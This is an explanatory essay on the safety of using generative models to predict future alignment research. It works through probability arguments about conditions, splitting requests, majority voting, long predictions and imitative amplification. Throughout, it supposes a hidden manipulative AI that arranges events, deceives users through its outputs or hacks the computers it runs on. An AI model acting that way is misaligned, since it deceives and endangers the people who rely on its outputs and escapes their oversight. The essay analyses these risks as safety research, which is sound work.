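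They advise planning in detail but putting as little of that detail as possible into the condition. Suppose better research could follow from a large donation, a new institute or a government programme. A condition that specifies the donor, the sum and the city is much less probable than one that any of these events could satisfy, and the extra detail may not improve the research. They also suggest using hindsight. If researchers pursued one approach because of some accident, and it later becomes clear that another would have worked, a world in which they chose the better approach may be quite probable and still very useful.

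### An AI that has to guess the condition

The worst case relies heavily on the manipulative AI knowing what the user will ask for. Suppose instead that it brings about the right condition with probability p. The formula becomes

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + p(1 − n))

With n at 0.99, c at 0.01 and p at 0.1, there are 99 natural worlds for every 10 manipulative ones, and the chance of a natural world rises from 50% to 91%. If p is smaller than c, the condition is evidence against a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept this point and note that it lowers the floor accordingly.

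A reader of *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggested that users could deliberately keep p low by drawing up ten equally good conditions and choosing one at random. The AI would then have at best a one-in-ten chance of guessing which one they chose. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the predicted world's politics in a useful direction.

A reply in the discussion explained why choosing the request at random gains little. Take four helpful events, of which at most one can happen, each with a probability of 1/8 in a natural world. If the user conditions on one picked at random, the AI guesses it with a probability of 1/4, so the condition is twice as likely in a manipulative world as in a natural one. If the user instead conditions on any one of the four happening, the probability is 1/2 in a natural world and 1 in a manipulative world, which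 is the same factor of two. Choosing at random is therefore equivalent to making a weaker request, and is safer only because it asks for less. If each event had a probability of 1/4, the randomly chosen condition would be equally likely in both worlds, but one of the four events would then be certain to happen anyway.

This works only if the events exclude one another. If all four could happen together, the AI could arrange them all and would not need to guess. The reader who made the suggestion accepted the argument, but the person who replied wanted a proof before giving up on randomisation, because more complicated cases might behave differently. One such case might be a predictor that accepts only specific texts. It is easy to write a report of one weather pattern but hard to write one that leaves open which of a thousand patterns occurred, so choosing a pattern at random would then be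 a practical way to make the weaker request.

### Odd human history or a hidden AI

Readers of *Conditioning Generative Models* had already argued about how strongly a strange condition points to an AI when they discussed Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000. One reader noticed that the researchers in that world would probably want to run predictions of their own. Another was willing to outlaw this, and guessed that such a world would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. That world would look odd, but its people could still solve alignment.

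The first reader thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a few years ago and was now putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people elsewhere would predict it and let it into their own world. The argument assumes that the present world is safe. If a future is very unlikely to follow from the present, more of its probability comes from other pasts, many of which may be dangerous. To be careful, this reader wanted to predict only worlds that are reasonably likely given the present.

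The other participant doubted that a model trained on vast amounts of real-world data would reason this way. The worry came partly from theoretical predictors that favour explanations with short descriptions, and a trained model may not share that preference. Neither participant explained why such a model should consider a hidden AI more likely than people who just happened to do something strange.

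To apply the formula, suppose the anti-computer religion and its ban have a one-in-a-million chance of arising naturally, and the chance of a manipulative AI is one in a thousand. The AI is then the likelier explanation if more than about one in a thousand such AIs would bring about this particular history. An AI could arrange countless strange histories, so strangeness alone is weak evidence of one. The evidence is much stronger when the history is also exactly what a user would want, as with a two-thousand-year ban that ends in a published solution to alignment. The first reader's caution seems right on that narrower point, although nobody in the discussion offered an estimate.

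### Probabilities that the user does not know

Both n and c are the model's estimates, and the user's may be quite different. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that has learned enough about international politics to rate a major nuclear war as extremely unlikely. A user who asks the model to suppose such a war, because it would slow AI research, might think its probability is one in ten. If the model's estimate is one in a thousand, the chance of a natural world at n = 0.99 is 9% instead of 91%. Users can try asking the model for its probabilities first when the prediction concerns the future, but this is considerably harder when they ask for a different version of the present.

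The value of n is uncertain for the same reason. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the user's own world contains no manipulative AI, since otherwise everything is already lost. The model's predictions may not reflect that assumption, because uncertainty about what other AI companies have built could alone lead it to assign a substantial probability to a hidden AI.

Even if the model has learned only from trustworthy people, n need not be high. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They analyse an idealised imitator that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives simpler rules more weight. Years of good behaviour can't rule out the simple hypothesis that people will behave well until some new kind of event happens and then do something completely different. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator therefore has to give some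 probability to actions that the people would never take. A second system that seeks reward while staying close to the imitator can then choose those actions.

More data helps surprisingly little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training. They also trained a language model to seek reward while staying close to Mixtral, an openly available model, and found a version of the problem that was bad but not catastrophic.

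The proof is about reward-seeking systems, not predictors that merely continue a text. But a demanding condition also selects rare outputs, often in unfamiliar situations. Suppose people would never do a certain harmful thing, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A condition with a probability of one in a hundred could raise this to one in ten. P(bad) in the bound must therefore be the probability the model assigns, however trustworthy the people are.

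The model's uncertainty can also help the user. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model given remarkably good alignment research from the present day might infer that the field is further along. This would limit how improbable the condition can become, and so how strange the predicted world has to be. Suppose today's researchers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a certain paper within a year. The model also assigns a 1% probability to the field being much more advanced than its data suggest, in which case the chance is 1 in 10. This possibility adds 1 in 1,000 to c, which makes the paper about eleven times as likely to appear naturally. At n = 0.99, the chance of a natural world rises from 1% to about 10%.

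This helps only if the model is uncertain how advanced the field is. A model trained on every paper in the field and on information about most of its researchers may assign a very low probability to such progress having occurred. Developers could remove the evidence against such progress from the training data, but the model would then have less information about the subject. It might also learn to predict the filtering instead of a world in which the research is further along.

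### Dangerous and useless failures

A condition fails dangerously when the model predicts text by an AI author, but other failures mostly waste the user's time. If a claim is hard to believe, for example, the text may be fiction or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues note that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit a serious book and an April Fools' Day post equally well. They also saw possible signs of this problem in a version of GPT-3.5, which often labelled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022 and authentic when the same excerpts had earlier dates. However, its labels were erratic, and it sometimes labelled an article authentic with a date of 2100 after labelling it inauthentic with a date of 2050.

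The remedy for fiction and parody is to add more observations. The textbook could still be online several days later, news outlets could report on it, specialists could publish detailed analyses, and well-known researchers could sign statements that the solution is valid. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect fiction to be a serious problem in the long run, because observations like these can identify a real document.

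Supporting details do much less to rule out a manipulative AI than to rule out a joke, because the AI could arrange all of them. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely explanations for the title, 98 are jokes, one is a real solution and one is a manipulative AI. Reports that would certainly follow a real solution or a manipulative AI, but only one joke in a hundred, would raise the chance of a real solution from 1% to about a third. They would raise the chance of a manipulative AI by the same amount. Without the reports, the user would probably have received a joke, which is useless but harmless.

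A condition can also be so unusual that the model treats it as a prompt somebody wrote for a predictor. The model may then continue with what a person would add to the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as an ordinary usefulness problem that AI companies have to solve anyway to sell their models.

The overconfident author is harder to classify. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn calls this character "Confused Alice". She sincerely believes that she is the world's best alignment researcher and has done well on a test of research tasks, but she is mistaken about her ability. An organisation can be confused in the same way. As one reader noted, a company's announcement that it has solved alignment fits a world in which the company is honestly mistaken. No AI has manipulated anyone in such a world, and a user who finds the error loses only some time. But the user might miss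 the error and build the system that the flawed paper describes.

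## Asking for more researchers

A user who needs more than one good paper can ask for more people to work on the problem, either by describing a single world in which the research field is much larger or by running many separate predictions and giving each a different part of the problem. Researchers in one large field can read each other's work and divide up the tasks, but a sudden hundredfold expansion is improbable, which makes a hidden AI more likely. Separate predictions can each stay close to the world as it is, but the researchers in one can't see the findings from another, and each additional run adds another chance that an AI wrote the paper.

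### Directing the researchers who already exist

A user can change what existing researchers work on before asking for more of them. Jermyn starts with an even simpler request, for the contents of the AI Alignment Forum five years from now, which needs no unusual condition and gives the user a five-year lead. The user can ask for a shorter period if five years leaves too much time for a dangerous AI to appear. Jermyn then suggests adding the condition that researchers concentrate on the parts of alignment the user considers most important.

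He likes a third request even better. The user lets five years of predicted research go by, then asks for a post in which the researchers explain what they wish they had done instead. The user might disagree with their reasons, but would learn about the pitfalls of a research programme without spending years on it. The post might also mention some of the failed ideas that published papers leave out.

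Redirecting people can have a large effect on a single topic. If a tenth of a field works on a topic and the condition raises this to half, the topic has five times as many researchers without anyone joining the field. Such a shift in fashion is easier to believe than a field that has quintupled in size. But even if everyone switched, the topic would have only ten times as many researchers as before. The user also has to pick the right topic.

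Jermyn therefore proposes running all three kinds of request side by side and using the answers to decide what to ask next. The predicted researchers don't consult predictions of their own, so the predictor doesn't have to predict itself, which would be circular.

### What a larger field produces

Economists have studied how much faster a field progresses when more people work in it. A common simplification is

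output = N^λ

where N is the number of researchers relative to the starting number, and λ (lambda) measures how well their work adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams make the same discovery. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

| Assumed λ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
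|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times the output | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 178 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The values of λ in the table are assumptions, and nobody has measured λ for alignment research.

The formula is part of a larger model by the economist Charles Jones, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

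(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the rate at which technology grows. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If research effort stays constant over time, the equation implies that N times as many researchers get as far in t years as the original number would in N^λ × t years. In five years, a hundred times as many researchers would do 50 years of the original field's work if λ = 0.5, but less than 13 years of it if λ = 0.2.

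Those 50 years of work may still achieve less than a user hopes, because of β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort has risen substantially across many industries and products while research productivity has fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the remaining problems in alignment become harder in the same way, many of the extra researchers would be needed just to keep progress steady.

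Bloom and colleagues' figures aren't enough to determine λ, because growing difficulty and duplicated work would both reduce output per researcher. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined existing estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a hundredfold increase in researchers would yield only 2.5 times the output. However, estimates tend to be higher when the input is measured as labour, which is closer to what a user would be adding. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals may have published certain results more readily than others.

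Erdil and colleagues give reasons to distrust any single estimate of λ. It is often unclear whom to count as a researcher. For progress in computer chess, one could count the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs, and in a young field the first number can grow far faster than the second. Spending is also hard to use as a measure, because doubling a budget may partly raise wages, and the next person hired may be less productive than average. Erdil and colleagues often find that no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. This is much more likely to reflect poor data than useless researchers. The uncertainty is large for a user, since a hundredfold expansion is more than 12 times as valuable if λ is 0.75 as it is if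 λ is 0.2.

A single value of λ also probably doesn't hold at every scale. At λ = 0.4, a thousand researchers get as much done as a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But they also get only as much done as one researcher who works 16 times as fast, which seems far too pessimistic for a thousand people with different skills.

At the other extreme, the formula is too optimistic. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, points out that it lets progress go arbitrarily fast if enough people join. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many there are, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He concludes that a field can use only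 a limited amount of research effort at any moment. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing up work and combining the results, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once.

Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the more important limit. If he is right, historical estimates of λ come from fields that had time to adapt as they grew. If a condition made the alignment field a hundred times larger within a year or two, the field would not have that time, so it might produce less than those estimates suggest. Many of the new researchers would also be beginners.

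A larger expansion is also less likely to happen naturally. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 10% for a tenfold expansion and 1% for a hundredfold one. If the predictor initially assigns a 99% probability to a natural world (n = 0.99), the risk of a manipulative AI is about 9% with the tenfold expansion and about 50% with the hundredfold one. At λ = 0.5, going from ten to a hundred times as many researchers raises output from 3.2 to 10 times the original. Few users should accept that much additional risk for roughly three times as much research.

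### Splitting a problem over separate predictions

Many smaller requests may be safer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting each prediction to a short period, so that a dangerous AI has little time to appear, and making up for the lost time by running many predictions on different parts of the problem. One of the first requests could be for a paper on how to divide up alignment research, so that the user doesn't have to work out all the parts alone.

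In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger work out when splitting is safer. They assume the same worst case as before, in which a manipulative AI can make any condition come about. Suppose a plan needs two independent steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of succeeding naturally, and n is 0.99. Out of 10,000 worlds, 9,900 are natural, and both steps succeed in 99 of these. Both also appear to succeed in all 100 manipulative worlds. So if the user requests both steps at once, the predicted world has about a 50% chance of being natural.

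If the user instead makes a separate request for each step, 990 natural worlds and 100 manipulative ones satisfy each condition. Each prediction has about a 90.8% chance of being natural, and the chance that both are natural is 0.908 × 0.908, or about 82%. The single request is riskier because the probabilities of the steps multiply in natural worlds, whereas an AI can arrange both steps as easily as one.

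The advantage grows quickly with the number of unlikely steps, but disappears when the steps are easy:

| Natural probability of each step | One request for everything | A separate request for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 50% | 82% |
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 9% | 75% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 99% | 98% |

With two easy steps, there is little to gain from weaker conditions, and the second prediction adds its own risk of a manipulative AI. For two steps with probabilities x₁ and x₂, the formulas imply that separate requests are safer whenever

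x₁ + x₂ < 2 − 1/n

At n = 0.99, the right side is about 0.99. Two steps with a 40% chance each are better taken separately, and two with a 60% chance each are better taken together.

Lucassen and Hubinger show that predicting one step and carrying out the other in reality is always worse than asking for both in one prediction, as long as the steps are independent. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of success, predicting only one of them gives a combined chance of about 9%, because the real step still fails nine times in ten.

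Splitting a request is most useful when its parts are independent. If one event could cause both steps, such as a large donation that pays for two research programmes, then both might succeed in 5% of natural worlds instead of 1%. A single request would then have about an 83% chance of being natural, slightly better than two separate ones.

The research must also be divisible into parts that don't depend on each other's results. One group can look for ways to detect deception while another studies how training changes a model's goals, and a third can collect objections to both. But if the second group needs the first group's results, the user has to put those results into the next condition, which causes serious problems. Hubinger and colleagues therefore rule out most forms of "factored cognition", in which people or models answer small questions and pass the answers to others who work on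 larger ones.

Even independent parts of the research have to fit together. In a single predicted institute, the people who study deception can tell their colleagues that a definition doesn't work, but in separate predictions, two groups may use incompatible definitions for five years, and only the user will notice. The user therefore has to do the work of a research director without being able to speak to the researchers until they have finished.

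Separate runs can also duplicate each other's ideas. Suppose a topic contains 100 ideas worth finding, and each run finds 20 of them at random. Ten runs would find about 89 different ideas. But if every run finds the same 20 obvious ideas, nine of the ten runs add nothing. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of current AI systems, whose copies share many biases. He suggests that even a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

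This might be less of a problem for a good predictor, because it could predict a hundred different researchers instead of one researcher a hundred times. The user could name different authors or give each run its own starting point. It is uncertain whether real models would then produce better research, because varying the starting points of AI agents has had mixed results. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and observing at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Running the same experiment with separate predictions would give a user a much more relevant estimate of λ than historical data on patents or wages.

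### How risk adds up over many runs

If reading a single manipulative output is fatal, as these researchers assume, then the user needs every run to be safe. When each run has an independent risk p, the probability of at least one manipulative output in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 1% risk of encountering a manipulative AI, the risk of encountering at least one is about 10% over 10 runs and 63% over 100. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly 1/p runs, where p is the risk per run, because a user can expect to make about that many before encountering a manipulative AI. To keep the total risk of 100 runs at 1%, the user would have to reduce the risk of each run to about 0.01%.

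The total is much lower if the runs tend to be safe or unsafe together. In the extreme case, either all 100 outputs come from people or all come from an AI, and the total risk is 1%, the same as for one run.

How much risk further runs add depends on whether the uncertainty is the model's or the user's. If the model gives a manipulative AI a probability of 1%, each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting one. But suppose the model has enough data about the world to be practically certain whether such an AI exists, and the user is 99% confident that the model's conclusion is "no". The user faces a 1% risk in the first run, and further runs add almost nothing, because they will all reflect the same conclusion.

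Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If there is a 10% chance that the model assigns a manipulative AI a probability of 10%, and practically none otherwise, the average risk per run is still 1%, but the risk over 100 runs is about 10%. A user who knows only the average can't tell whether 100 runs carry a risk of 1%, 10% or 63%.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* gives a reason for optimism, which is that a capable model is likely to have far more information about the state of the world than its users do. The larger this gap, the more strongly the runs are correlated from the users' point of view. But a manipulative AI could weaken the correlation by hiding. If such an AI would leave no trace on the internet, the model can't infer much from the absence of traces, and has to assign some probability to a hidden AI in every prediction. This makes the runs more independent,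 so a large number of them is more dangerous, even though the average risk per run stays the same.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated across runs if the conditions are similar enough. A user who wants a hundred different research papers could try to keep the description of the world the same in every run and change only the title at the end. This won't help if the model is uncertain, because it can still draw a natural world in one run and a manipulative world in the next.

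Whether a high total risk is acceptable depends on how bad things would be without the predictions. In one of Lucassen and Hubinger's examples, people will need 35 years on average to solve alignment, and dangerous AI will arrive in 25 years on average, both with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two dates are independent, people have about an 8% chance of finishing in time. If 100 predictions would save ten years of work, that chance rises to 50%. Even if the runs have a 63% chance of including a manipulative output, the chance of success is about 18%, more than twice the chance without them. If the runs are fully correlated and the total risk is 1%, the chance of success is nearly 50%.

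The same 100 runs can be a bad idea when people start in a better situation. If they need only 25 years on average, they already have a 50% chance of finishing in time. Saving ten years would raise this to 92%, but a 63% risk of manipulation would reduce the overall chance of success to about 34%.

### What majority voting can do

One possible safeguard is to ask the same question several times and accept the most common answer. Hubinger and colleagues briefly mention this as a way to make a large number of runs safer. With three independent runs and a 1% risk of manipulation in each, the probability that at least two are manipulative is about 0.03%. If a user asked 100 questions with three runs each, there would be about a 3% chance that manipulative answers form the majority on at least one question. With only one run per question, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one manipulative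 answer.

But the user now needs 300 runs, and the probability that at least one contains a manipulative output is about 95%. Voting therefore helps only if a manipulative output does no harm when it loses the vote. A program would have to compare the outputs and show only the winner, because a person counting the votes would have to read the outputs the user is trying to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough, because the model might predict that the AI would try to hack the computers it is running on.

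Voting does not reduce fully correlated risk. If all three runs predict the same AI, that AI wins every vote, and the risk stays at 1%. When the risk per run is above one half, voting increases it even if the runs are independent, so voting can't fix a condition that is too improbable to be believable.

It also suits some kinds of work much better than others. A program can easily count how many runs output "yes" when asked whether a proof contains an error. It can't count votes among three long papers that approach a problem in different ways, and a user who wants new ideas may be looking for the one idea that only one run produced. A mistake that most human researchers make will also tend to win the vote.

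## Asking for more years of research

Adding researchers or making more separate predictions helps much less with serial research, in which each step depends on the result of the one before, than with work that people can divide up. To get more serial research, a user has to ask for more time in the predicted world, and the longer the period, the more likely it is that somebody there builds an advanced AI before the research is finished.

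### Why some research takes years regardless of headcount

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates the problem with invented figures. Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years however many people join, so the whole problem takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

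Soares thinks many people can observe how AI systems behave in parallel, but that theory is much harder to divide among researchers. In the worst case, a field needs a new generation who learned a half-finished theory when young and can invent a different way of seeing the problem. He thinks this happened in quantum physics and in parts of mathematics. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum post that asks for ways around the problem, repeats two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Such work seems to require that "some researcher retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years".

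One reader objected that these examples all come from theory, which is unusually serial, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone works that out, a huge number of engineers could help. Both sides may be right about different parts of the field. AI agents have already reduced several well-understood kinds of misbehaviour within days, but that is little evidence of how long it would take to find the right concepts for a more capable system.

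Experiments can be serial too. Trammell points out that parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. With more computers, researchers can run more experiments at once, but they need faster chips or similar advances to shorten any single experiment.

### Five more years

Jermyn's request for a forecast of the AI Alignment Forum five years from now is the mildest, and it gives the predictor little evidence of an AI that already exists. But *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* also identifies a risk that people in the predicted world will build a manipulative AI during the years being predicted. A ten-year forecast might be fine, but a thousand-year forecast would probably include such an AI.

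If the chance of such an AI arising is the same every year, the risk adds up over the years as it does over separate runs. At 2% a year, the total risk is about 10% over 5 years and 64% over 50 years.

The 2% is an assumption, and forecasts differ widely. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence. The panel defined this as AI that outperforms top experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. A constant chance of about 3% a year would produce that median, though not every such AI would be manipulative. However, the *State of AI Report 2026*, which Lee also discusses, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2027, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive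 that year. If the risk were 20% a year, it would be 67% over five years.

The request has also become less suitable since Jermyn proposed it in 2022. AI agents now do alignment research, so a forecast of the forum in five years would probably include a lot of text written by AI. A user who wants human work has to describe a world in which AI develops more slowly.

### Conditions that delay AI

Jermyn's first suggestion is for the user to add the condition that the United States bans the export of designs for machine learning chips. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, so the ban would set AI back by a few years while companies built new factories in the United States. Jermyn considers this condition fairly mild, because the country has a long history of protectionist policies and could present the ban as a matter of national security.

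A few years' delay may not be enough to justify the condition. Suppose the predictor initially gives a natural world a probability of 99% (n = 0.99) and the annual risk is 2%. If the export ban has a 20% chance of happening naturally, adding it lowers the chance of a natural world from 99% to 95%, which cancels the benefit of about two years' delay. If the ban has only a 10% chance, it has to delay AI by more than four years to be worth including.

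Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the predictor about worlds with larger shocks, such as a catastrophic solar flare, the loss of chip factories or a nuclear war. A war might delay AI by decades, but it would also leave fewer researchers, with less money and worse equipment. The extra time could be worth these losses for theoretical work that a few people can do over many years, but it would not be for work that needs large laboratories.

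Jermyn also considers redirecting a whole civilisation. He imagines a new religion that sees dignity only in the products of human work, and whose followers prefer exploring space to developing AI. He thinks the user should first set conditions that make AI extremely unlikely during the period, and then look for a path to the new culture in small steps, perhaps a month at a time. If the user starts instead with several unlikely changes in human values, the most probable explanation may be an AI that is manipulating people.

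This order reduces the risk that people build an AI before the culture changes, but not the risk that an AI already exists in secret and arranges both the export ban and the religion. Small steps don't avoid this problem, because the user still ends up with a history in which all of them happened, and the natural probability (c) of that history may be very low.

### Patient Research

*Conditioning Generative Models* describes the longest prediction, which is of an alignment textbook published in the year 4000, after a ban on machine learning research that began in 2000. Jermyn calls this approach "Patient Research". In that world, regulators check optimisation software as strictly as aircraft software, and computers can run only programs that the authorities have approved. Some people break the rules, but none of their systems reaches human level in any area covered by a benchmark. The textbook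 includes proofs that its methods work, and people later build programs to check the proofs.

Jermyn recognises that he might have underestimated how much time or money the problem needs. If so, a correct human textbook would be very unlikely to appear by the year 4000, and the condition would favour worlds in which somebody built an AI or the researchers are mistaken. He suggests requesting several textbooks from worlds with different dates, budgets and restrictions, comparing them, and checking their proofs with the user's own software. These checks could reveal honest mistakes, but they're much less useful against a manipulative AI if reading even one of its textbooks is fatal.

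Two thousand years is also a long time for a ban to hold. If a ban cut the risk of a manipulative AI to 0.1% a year, the total risk would be only 5% over 50 years, but 86% over 2,000 years. To keep the total risk at 10% over 2,000 years, the ban would have to cut the annual risk to about 1 in 19,000.

The ban must also be believable in the first place. If it has a 1% chance of happening naturally and n is 0.99, adding it roughly halves the chance that the predicted world starts out natural, from 99% to 50%. The chance that people write the final output is this probability multiplied by the chance that no manipulative AI arises during the period:

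| Length of the prediction | People write the output, no ban (2% risk a year) | People write the output, ban (0.1% risk a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 89% | 50% |
| 20 years | 66% | 49% |
| 50 years | 36% | 47% |
| 100 years | 13% | 45% |
| 500 years | less than 0.01% | 30% |
| 2,000 years | practically zero | 7% |

On these assumptions, the ban makes a prediction safer only if it covers more than about 36 years. For anything shorter, the ban raises the risk of an AI that already exists by more than it lowers the risk of a new one.

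The figures for the ban are also optimistic, because they count only the chance that people adopt it and ignore the chance that they later repeal it. If the chance of repeal were 1 in 500 each year, the ban would last 2,000 years in fewer than 2% of the worlds that adopt it. A condition describing all 2,000 years of the ban would then have a natural probability of about 0.02%, and the chance that the world starts out natural would fall from 50% to about 2%. The user could leave the later history out of the condition, but the model might then predict that people repeal the ban and build an AI.

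### How long a prediction should be

The best number of years to ask for depends on how much the extra research would achieve. At an annual risk of 2%, another year is worthwhile only if it raises the user's chance of success, assuming people write the output, by more than about 2% of its current value. For example, if the research so far would give the user a 50% chance of solving the problem, another year must raise that chance above about 51%.

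In Soares's example, the last serial pieces are finished only after 25 years. Extending a prediction from 15 to 20 years would raise the risk of a manipulative AI arising along the way from about 26% to 33% without completing any of those pieces, although partial results might still be useful. At 25 years, the risk is 40%. Adding the ban to the conditions lowers this to about 2%, but the world then has only a 50% chance of being natural to begin with, so the shorter list without the ban is still safer overall.

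Lucassen and Hubinger recommend fitting as much work as possible into each prediction before the risk of a new AI starts to rise quickly. A user who will accept a 10% total risk can ask for about five years if the risk is 2% a year, or about 105 years if it is 0.1% a year. With a 1% limit, these periods shrink to six months and ten years. A user should therefore begin with a short prediction and few conditions, and ask for decades only for serial work important enough to justify the risk.

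Long predictions become much more attractive if n is higher. At n = 0.9999, the ban leaves a 99% chance that the world is natural at the start, and the probability that people write the output of a 50-year prediction is about 94%.

One way to ask for more years of research is to start in the past, when a hidden AI was less likely. Hubinger and colleagues consider training a model only on data up to some earlier date and predicting no further than the present. But this limits the user to the years between the two dates and excludes recent data from training. Jermyn suspects that a model trained only on text from before the internet would have too little to learn from.

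The alternative is to train the model on everything and ask for predictions given a different past, as in Patient Research. Hubinger and colleagues think this could make very long predictions possible if the model handles such conditions well. But data from after 2000 is strong evidence that nobody banned machine learning that year. A model trained on it might treat the request as fiction, or as a sign that an AI had manipulated the past. It might also treat its own existence as fixed and predict a history in which people eventually build it, which the ban is supposed to prevent.

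Jermyn later assumed that models could not reliably predict alternative pasts. For example, if a user described a world without an industrial revolution, the model might still predict aeroplanes because they appear so often in its training data. He therefore limited himself to conditions about the future, where n is lower.

### Feeding results back into the condition

A user could try several short predictions instead of one long one. The user would ask for five years of research, add the results to the condition as if they existed today, and then ask for the next five years. Ten rounds would seem to give 50 years of research without predicting more than five years ahead at a time.

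The difficulty is that five years of research would have to appear overnight. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a year of research is less likely to appear suddenly than over a year, and the problem grows as more results accumulate. Suppose that five years of research has a 1% chance of arriving early by natural means, and ten years a 0.01% chance. At n = 0.99, the first prediction has a 99% chance of starting in a natural world. The second, which starts with five years of research already present, has a 50% chance, and the third, which starts with ten, has a 1% chance.

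Even without this problem, short predictions might not reduce the risk of a new AI. If the risk is a constant 2% a year, three independent five-year predictions have a combined risk of about 26%, the same as one fifteen-year prediction. Chaining them helps only if the next five years are safer than the ten after that. This is plausible because AI is improving, but the benefit has to outweigh the fact that each new starting point is less probable than the last.

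The start can become only so improbable before the model should attribute the research to a predictor like itself, which is the correct explanation. Hubinger and colleagues still consider this dangerous, because the model may not expect that predictor to be aligned. Another problem arises if the model attributes the research to itself, because almost anything it writes next is then a correct prediction of what it would write.

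A user can avoid the sudden arrival of research by having the model write the papers in order within one prediction, each with its own date. Later papers can then build on earlier ones that appeared at believable times. But this is a long prediction, so it carries the full risk that an AI arises during the period, and the model still has to continue from text it wrote itself.

Reading the results and using them to choose better questions is safer, because the user doesn't have to put the results into the condition. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how to connect predictions efficiently when the research itself has to carry over from one to the next. Real researchers could study and publish the results. The advance would then be a fact about the present, and a later model could learn about it from its training data. However, Hubinger and colleagues warn that each unusual action based on a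 prediction makes the real world stranger, which raises the probability that future models assign to a manipulative AI. They recommend taking a few reasonable actions with broad effects instead of many narrow ones.

### Imitative amplification

Another method is meant to build long chains of reasoning into the model during training. Hubinger (2020) describes imitative amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The person then answers questions with the improved model's help, and the process repeats.

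Suppose the first model is no help, and in later rounds the person divides each question into four parts for the model to answer. After one round, the model imitates one person. After two rounds, it imitates a person with four assistants, and after three rounds, a group of 21 people at three levels. With unlimited training, it would imitate an endless tree of people consulting one another. Paul Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each level can use answers from the level below, so the tree can carry out many steps that depend on one another.

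It can do so only if people can break the problem into easier questions. Hubinger notes that the method would fall short if difficult tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. This is a particular concern for the theoretical work Soares describes, because someone who spends years on one problem may learn to see it differently without writing down a question that an assistant could answer.

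Imitative amplification has much the same problem for a predictor as feeding results back. Developers train the model on answers it helped produce, which makes it more likely to predict an AI author. It may also start predicting itself, in which case several different outcomes could be self-fulfilling.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a hopeful reply. If the model infers what is happening and predicts the answers it would give at the end of the process, the developers get the same answers they were going to get anyway. If the finished process would have been safe, predicting its result early should be just as safe and would speed up training.

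They add two qualifications. First, the model has to predict the actual result of the process. If it predicts a hostile superintelligence that is pretending to take part, later models will learn from that text, which may corrupt the whole process. Second, an early prediction can change the result. In theory, only one result is possible if people always divide a question into strictly easier ones. In practice, some questions may lead back to themselves, and training has to stop after a limited number of rounds. The early models' guesses could then determine the outcome, and might lead to one that makes the world easier to predict rather than one that is good for people.

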